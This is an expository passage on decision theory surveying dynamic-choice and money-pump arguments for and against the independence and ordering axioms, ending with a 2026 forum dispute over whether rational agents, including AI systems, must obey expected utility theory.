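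Seidenfeld's second reply, in *The Independence Postulate, Hypothetical and Called-off Acts* (2000), considers acts that are called off unless some event occurs, like a bet on a match that is void if it rains. It does not start from dynamic substitution. Seidenfeld assumes that the event doesn't matter to the agent in itself and that her preferences are stable, so when the event occurs she will choose what she would now choose supposing it occurs. From a failure of independence, he constructs two called-off acts that are both admissible in the same sequential decision, even though she strictly prefers one of them.

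The two plans in Rabinowicz's tree have this form. At the second node the agent may take either Y or $Y, so both plans seem admissible, but at the start she prefers the plan with Y. If both plans were admissible, this would be a real inconsistency, because an option should not be admissible when a better one is available. But an agent who solves the tree once for each tied option would deny that both are admissible. On her view, she may take either prize if she reaches the second node without a plan, but at the start she should plan on Y. So the second reply also needs some restriction on how the agent treats ties.

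In 2010, Steele reviewed the criticisms and likewise took ties to be the central issue. She concluded that Seidenfeld's argument, understood this way, is much more persuasive than his critics had thought. She also considered how someone might still resist his conclusion.

The argument is appealing partly because it is strange to care now about a choice that one knows one won't care about later. The agent who violates independence would pay at the start to make sure she takes Y, but would pay nothing for it at the second node. An agent who follows Levi's rule is never in this position.

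She does have a related problem with options that are permissible but not equally good. In the tree with the coin, the value of waiting to her depended on whether she would later buy or decline the lottery, and her rule allowed both. Anyone who thinks it is a serious fault to depend on one's own unpredictable choices should worry about both agents. Seidenfeld's contrast between them is sharp only if ties differ in some important way from other cases where more than one option is permissible.

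### Thoma's dilemma

The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), asks what arguments from decision trees could show even if they avoided these problems. Such arguments are supposed to show that someone who violates independence does badly by her own standards. To judge that, we need to know what her ultimate ends are, including whether her attitudes to lotteries are among them or only concern the means to good outcomes.

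Suppose they are among her ends. If only the lotteries still open to her matter at each point, an agent with Allais's preferences is right to take the million after E and has no reason to regret departing from an earlier plan. If the lotteries she faced at the start still matter, as Machina seems to think, she should take the gamble. The first view supports the requirement to follow her current preferences, and the second supports the requirement to keep to the best initial plan, but an argument for independence needs both requirements.

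This view also makes it hard to criticise someone even for accepting a sure loss. Someone who wanted certainty enough for its own sake might prefer a safe option to a risky one that would turn out better whatever happened. If certainty is one of her ends, she serves it well by choosing the safe option.

If only outcomes matter, a sure loss is a clear failure. Thoma's example is an agent who, like the one in Bradley and Steele's tree, pays a small fee to bind herself in advance to the 10% chance of $5 million. She could have had the same chance without the fee by declining to bind herself and then taking the gamble. Seidenfeld answers that a sophisticated agent can't follow this plan, since she knows she would take the million instead. Thoma replies that the plan is unavailable only because the agent insists on following her preference between the million and the gamble, which she doesn't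 have to do if only outcomes matter.

To see why, suppose a Cookie Monster cares only about how many cookies it eats, and can either have 40 or toss a coin for 100. Neither choice seems irrational, because its desire for cookies doesn't determine how much risk to take in pursuing them, though giving up 99 cookies for the same coin toss would seem irrational. In the same way, an agent who cares only about money may take either the million or the gamble. Taking the gamble after E goes against one of her preferences, but it is still a reasonable way to pursue money, and it saves her the fee, so she can avoid the loss without giving up her preferences.

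Thoma's main targets are Hammond's argument and the argument from sure loss, but the dilemma is also a problem for Seidenfeld. If lotteries are among the agent's ends, then swapping Y for $Y removes something she wanted at the start, so her first move unsurprisingly changes. If only outcomes matter, she need not plan backward from preferences she is free to set aside, and Seidenfeld's proof loses one of its premises.

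Many decision theorists, including Levi and Steele, doubt that acting against one's preferences can be rational. Thoma suspects that they are treating preferences between lotteries as ends. They could instead say that such a preference is the agent's considered judgement about which option best serves her ends, and that ignoring it is irrational even if a different judgement would have been just as reasonable. The second half of the dilemma depends on rejecting that view.

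## The case for keeping both axioms: Hammond and later coherence arguments

On Hammond's view, Seidenfeld's test is too easy on people who give up ordering, whereas McClennen thought it was unfair to people who give up independence. Hammond, who defends both axioms, commented on Seidenfeld's paper in *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988). The same year he published a theorem that derives both axioms from conditions on how an agent behaves in decision trees. An agent who follows Levi's rule passes Seidenfeld's test but does not meet Hammond's conditions.

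### Hammond's theorem

Hammond assumes that the agent has a way of behaving in every finite decision tree. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, set out his two conditions on that behaviour. First, at any node, she must do what she would do if the tree began there. Second, she must end up with the same consequences in any two trees that offer the same consequences.

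Suppose an agent will choose between X and Y if a chance event with probability p happens, and will get Z if it doesn't. Planning to take X gives her the lottery XpZ, and planning to take Y gives her YpZ, so she must take X in this tree exactly when she would take XpZ in a single choice between the two lotteries. She must also take X in this tree exactly when she would take it in a single choice between X and Y. So she chooses X over Y exactly when she chooses XpZ over YpZ, as independence requires.

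Ordering follows from trees with two choices in a row, and Levi's rule shows what can happen without it. When Levi's agent is offered the bet on E (A), the bet against it (B) and the sure 0.4 (C), she may choose A or B but not C. If she must instead first either take A or go on to choose between B and C, she may go on, since that is the way to get B. But once A is gone, her rule allows C as well. So she may end up with C, which she may not choose when all three options are offered together.

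Seidenfeld's test does not detect this, because it swaps only options that are equally good for her, and B and C are not. Hammond's conditions forbid it. They require that if any of the options she may choose from a set are also in a smaller set drawn from it, then those are exactly the options she may choose from the smaller set. She may choose B but not C from all three, so the conditions allow her to choose only B from the pair. An agent whose choices always meet this requirement must be choosing according to a complete and transitive ranking.

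Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) restates the theorem in terms of regret. He takes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference seems trifling. The man then reflects that if he already had the car, he would never spend that much on a radio. Hammond is interested in this kind of regret, over a mistake the man could have foreseen, and not in bad luck or feelings of disappointment.

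In the formal version, a consequence is regrettable if the agent would turn it down given everything else available. Her preferences pass the test if, in every finite tree, some way of behaving leads her at each node to exactly the consequences that are not regrettable. Hammond proves that they pass exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strict form of Savage's sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence for events without known probabilities. He notes that this rules out both Allais's preferences and ranges of probabilities like those in Levi's theory.

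Hammond builds completeness into his definitions by counting two options as equally good whenever the agent may choose either from the pair. Levi's agent may choose either A or C, and she still could if A paid 0.01 more. By Hammond's definition, C is then as good as both versions of A. Since one version is better than the other, she violates transitivity. Levi would answer that his agent never found A and C equally good. But this doesn't help her in the tree with A, B and C, because the problem there depends only on what she may choose.

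### Trees and plans

Levi replied to Hammond by rejecting the condition that only the available consequences matter. That condition treats a tree as a single choice among all the plans it contains. According to Levi, an agent at the first node can choose only her first move. Her later moves are not yet options, and she has to predict them as she would predict anything else. Going on to a choice between B and C therefore differs from choosing B, and she may treat the tree differently from a single choice among all three.

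People who violate independence can give the same reply. The sophisticated agent with Allais's preferences also denies that every plan in a tree is available to her, since she knows she would take the million. If Levi's reply succeeds, Hammond's theorem does not count against her either, and Seidenfeld needs his own test to argue against her.

Huntley and Troffaes consider an agent who does treat a tree as a single choice among plans. She applies her rule to all the plans at the start, then applies it again to only the part of the tree after a later node. They prove that, apart from a technical condition, the two answers agree in every tree exactly when the rule ranks all options in one order and satisfies a form of independence. The proof does not assume that the agent has probabilities or utilities.

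Huntley and Troffaes's *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (2012) shows that two simple kinds of tree are enough to test any rule. The results below for the three rules discussed so far assume that every probability function in the agent's set assigns every event a positive probability.

| Rule | A chance event, then a choice | A choice, then another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Always agrees | Always agrees |
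| E-admissibility | Always agrees | Can disagree |
| Γ-maximin | Can disagree | Always agrees |

Seidenfeld was right, then, that giving up independence and giving up ordering lead to different problems in decision trees, but Levi's rule, which gives up ordering, still leads to problems. In one example, an agent can take a sure 2 or go on to choose between a sure 1 and a gamble. The gamble is worth 3 on one of her probability functions and −3 on the other. She may go on, because on the first function the gamble is the best of the three options. Once there, she may take the 1, because on the second function the gamble is worth less, and so end up with 1 after turning down 2.

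The failure is limited, though. If Levi's rule allows a plan for the whole tree, it still allows each move in that plan when the agent comes to make it, but it also lets her leave the plan.

Huntley and Troffaes suggest a method of Seidenfeld's for an agent who wants the answers to agree but cannot rank all her options. She treats a later choice among several permissible options as a chance event about which she knows nothing. Even with this method, she may go on in the example and then settle for 1, because going on is still best under any probability function on which she is likely enough both to take the gamble and to win it.

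### Paying to avoid a choice

Hammond's conditions restrict how an agent behaves, but someone who breaks them can ask what she loses. Money-pump arguments are meant to answer that question.

Gustafsson gave such an argument against agents who violate independence in 2020, using much the same choice that Thoma's agent faced. An agent who prefers X to Y, but YpZ to XpZ, pays a small fee for YpZ because she foresees that if she declined, she would later choose X over Y and so end up with XpZ. But she could have had YpZ for free by declining to pay and then choosing Y. If the same event decides both lotteries, paying leaves her worse off by the fee than that plan would have, whatever happens.

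Gustafsson lists the argument's assumptions in his 2022 book:

- The agent plans backward, at least at nodes she can reach without having made an irrational choice.
- Whether a move is rational depends only on what she can still reach from that node.
- If she prefers one thing to another, she would still prefer it at some small cost.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
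- Preferences are irrational if they would force her to do something irrational in any possible situation, however unlikely.
- The tree is a possible situation.

A resolute agent rejects the second assumption. A sophisticated agent can accept it and object that the free plan was never available to her because she would not have carried it out. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given her preferences, but he faults the preferences because they make the free plan unavailable to her.

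This pump works only against someone who prefers X to Y, and a person who makes Allais's original pair of choices may not have that preference. Gustafsson's tree for such a person, adapted from one of Raiffa's, begins with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, she holds a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, and she can pay $10 to swap it for a sure million. If it lands tails, she holds an 11% chance of $1 million, and she can pay $10 to swap it for a 10% chance of $5 million.

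With Allais's preferences, she pays $10 to swap whichever way the toss goes. Before the toss, that gives her a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, less $10 in every case. Refusing both swaps would have given her the same chances without losing the $10. Looking ahead does not help, because she has no move to make before the toss.

Neither tree is enough to establish expected utility theory. Someone might prefer X to Y but find XpZ and YpZ equally good, or be unable to compare them. To rule this out, Gustafsson must also assume completeness and transitivity, so his full case for independence depends on ordering. In a footnote to the 2020 paper, he remarked that arguments of this kind did not seem able to support completeness.

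### Elga's two bets

Elga's two bets, published in 2010, cast doubt on whether dropping ordering is as safe as that remark might suggest. An agent knows that someone is about to offer her two bets on a proposition H, one straight after the other, and that her opinion about H will not change in between. Let x be the probability of H.

| What she takes | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value |
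|---|---|---|---|
| First bet only | −$10 | $15 | 15 − 25x |
| Second bet only | $15 | −$10 | 25x − 10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first bet is favourable when x is below 0.6 and the second when x is above 0.4, so an agent with a single probability for H will find at least one of them favourable. But suppose x ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. She may refuse the first bet because taking only the second is best when x is high. She may then refuse the second because it is a bad bet when x is low. She ends up with nothing, although taking both bets would have guaranteed her $5.

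She has not violated dynamic substitution. After refusing the first bet, she chooses between the second bet and nothing. These are not equally good for her, because their expected values differ on almost every function in her set, so the principle doesn't cover swapping one for the other. An agent can therefore be coherent by Seidenfeld's standard and still give up $5 that she knew she could have.

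Levi's defenders can reply that an agent who gives up ordering doesn't have to refuse both. She only might lose out, whereas an agent who violates independence has to pay Gustafsson's fee. Gustafsson accepts that an exploiter could not rely on the agent who gives up ordering. Still, a theory of rational choice seems defective if it allows her to refuse both knowingly.

Another reply is that refusing both bets is irrational even though neither refusal is irrational by itself. Gustafsson objects that a requirement not to refuse both could not guide anyone, because we make choices one at a time. When someone faces the second bet, either she has to take it or she may refuse it.

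A better reply appeals to plans. Refusing both bets is not an E-admissible plan, since taking both is worth $5 more under every one of her probability functions. She can adopt one of the other three plans and keep to it. This is less demanding than resolute choice is for someone with Allais's preferences, who has to take Y while preferring X, because her plan only settles choices in which she has no preference. But it makes her later choice depend on the past. Someone who was never offered the first bet may refuse the second, and it is hard to see why an offer that has already gone should make the difference.

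She could instead be cautious about her own later choices. Gustafsson considers a rule against making a move that could turn out worse than the alternative, unless it could also turn out better. Under this rule, she must take the first of Elga's bets. Refusing it could leave her with nothing when she could have had $5, and she doesn't prefer any result of refusing it to any result of taking it.

### A money pump against incomplete preferences

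In his 2022 book, Gustafsson uses this cautious rule to argue for completeness after all. Take the agent who cannot rank a career in law and a career in music, even if one of them is made slightly worse. She has the career in law. Someone makes her up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one. She reasons backward from the last offer.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she does |
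|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | Music, less $1 | Law | Either |
| Third | Music | Law, or music less $1 | Accepts |
| Second | Law, less $2 | Music | Either |
| First | Law, less $1 | Music, or law less $2 | Accepts |

She accepts the third offer because refusing could leave her with music minus $1, and could not get her anything she prefers to music. She accepts the first offer for the same reason, since refusing could lead to law minus $2. So she pays $1 for a career she could have kept by refusing all four offers. Unlike Elga's bets, this pump forces her to pay if she has to be cautious.

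Levi's rule does not require this caution. Bradley and Steele's version of it permits her to refuse every offer, because whenever law is better than music, refusing could leave her with law at no cost. Gustafsson therefore needs to show that rationality requires caution.

His argument starts from a shorter tree, in which she can keep law or go on to choose between music and law less $1. Suppose she goes on and takes law less $1. She has lost $1 and gained nothing, so one of her two choices was irrational. It was the first, because she had no preference between the options in the second. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what she actually does later, so going on is irrational even if she then takes music.

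One might object that going on is harmless if she is certain she will take music, perhaps because she always settles such choices the same way. Gustafsson replies that this blocks the argument only if it would be irrational for her to depart from her usual way of settling them. That would conflict with his assumption that only what she can still reach matters. Someone who relies on plans to deal with Elga's bets has already given up that assumption, at least for choices between options she can't rank, so the pump raises no new problem for her. But if she accepts the assumption, the caution that protects her from Elga's loss exposes her to this one.

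### A recent dispute about exploitation

*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before they found consistent geometries without it. The essay interprets Hammond's argument as showing that independence follows if an agent keeps to her plans and also ignores branches of the tree that are no longer possible. Keeping to her plans is enough to prevent exploitation, so independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding it. The essay concludes that expected utility theory is a poor description of people, AI systems and any future superintelligence, although much work on AI alignment assumes that sufficiently rational agents would follow it.

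The essay originally said that both sophisticated and resolute agents are immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that sophisticated agents are not immune on the usual definition, since they can end up paying for something they could have had for free. The author added a correction crediting Thornley, and now holds that sophisticated agents are exploitable in a way that resolute agents are not. The essay's case therefore depends on resolute choice.

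The essay also cites the many theories that relax independence as a sign that the axiom is too strong. Thornley answered that some of the best known, such as cumulative prospect theory, describe how people choose, not how they should. He also made the familiar point that Allais's choices don't violate independence if disappointment counts as part of the outcome. The author gave the standard reply that this could be used to excuse any choice.

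Thornley's remaining objection was that the essay ignores the arguments against resolute choice, such as Gustafsson's. Gustafsson argues that an agent who follows her plan while preferring to abandon it acts against her own preferences, and that if she changes her preferences to fit the plan, she is no longer defending the ones she started with. The author replied with the example of an investor who maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth. She wants the same thing at every node, so she neither acts against her preferences nor revises them.

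Other readers doubted that this investor violates independence. When gains compound, maximising long-run growth is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which is a form of expected utility. The author answered that the two differ when gains add up instead of compounding, because the investor then becomes neutral about risk. One reader pointed out that expected utility maximisers stick to their plans too. To support the essay's conclusion, the author would need a case where the investor sticks to a plan that she would abandon if she considered only what was still possible.
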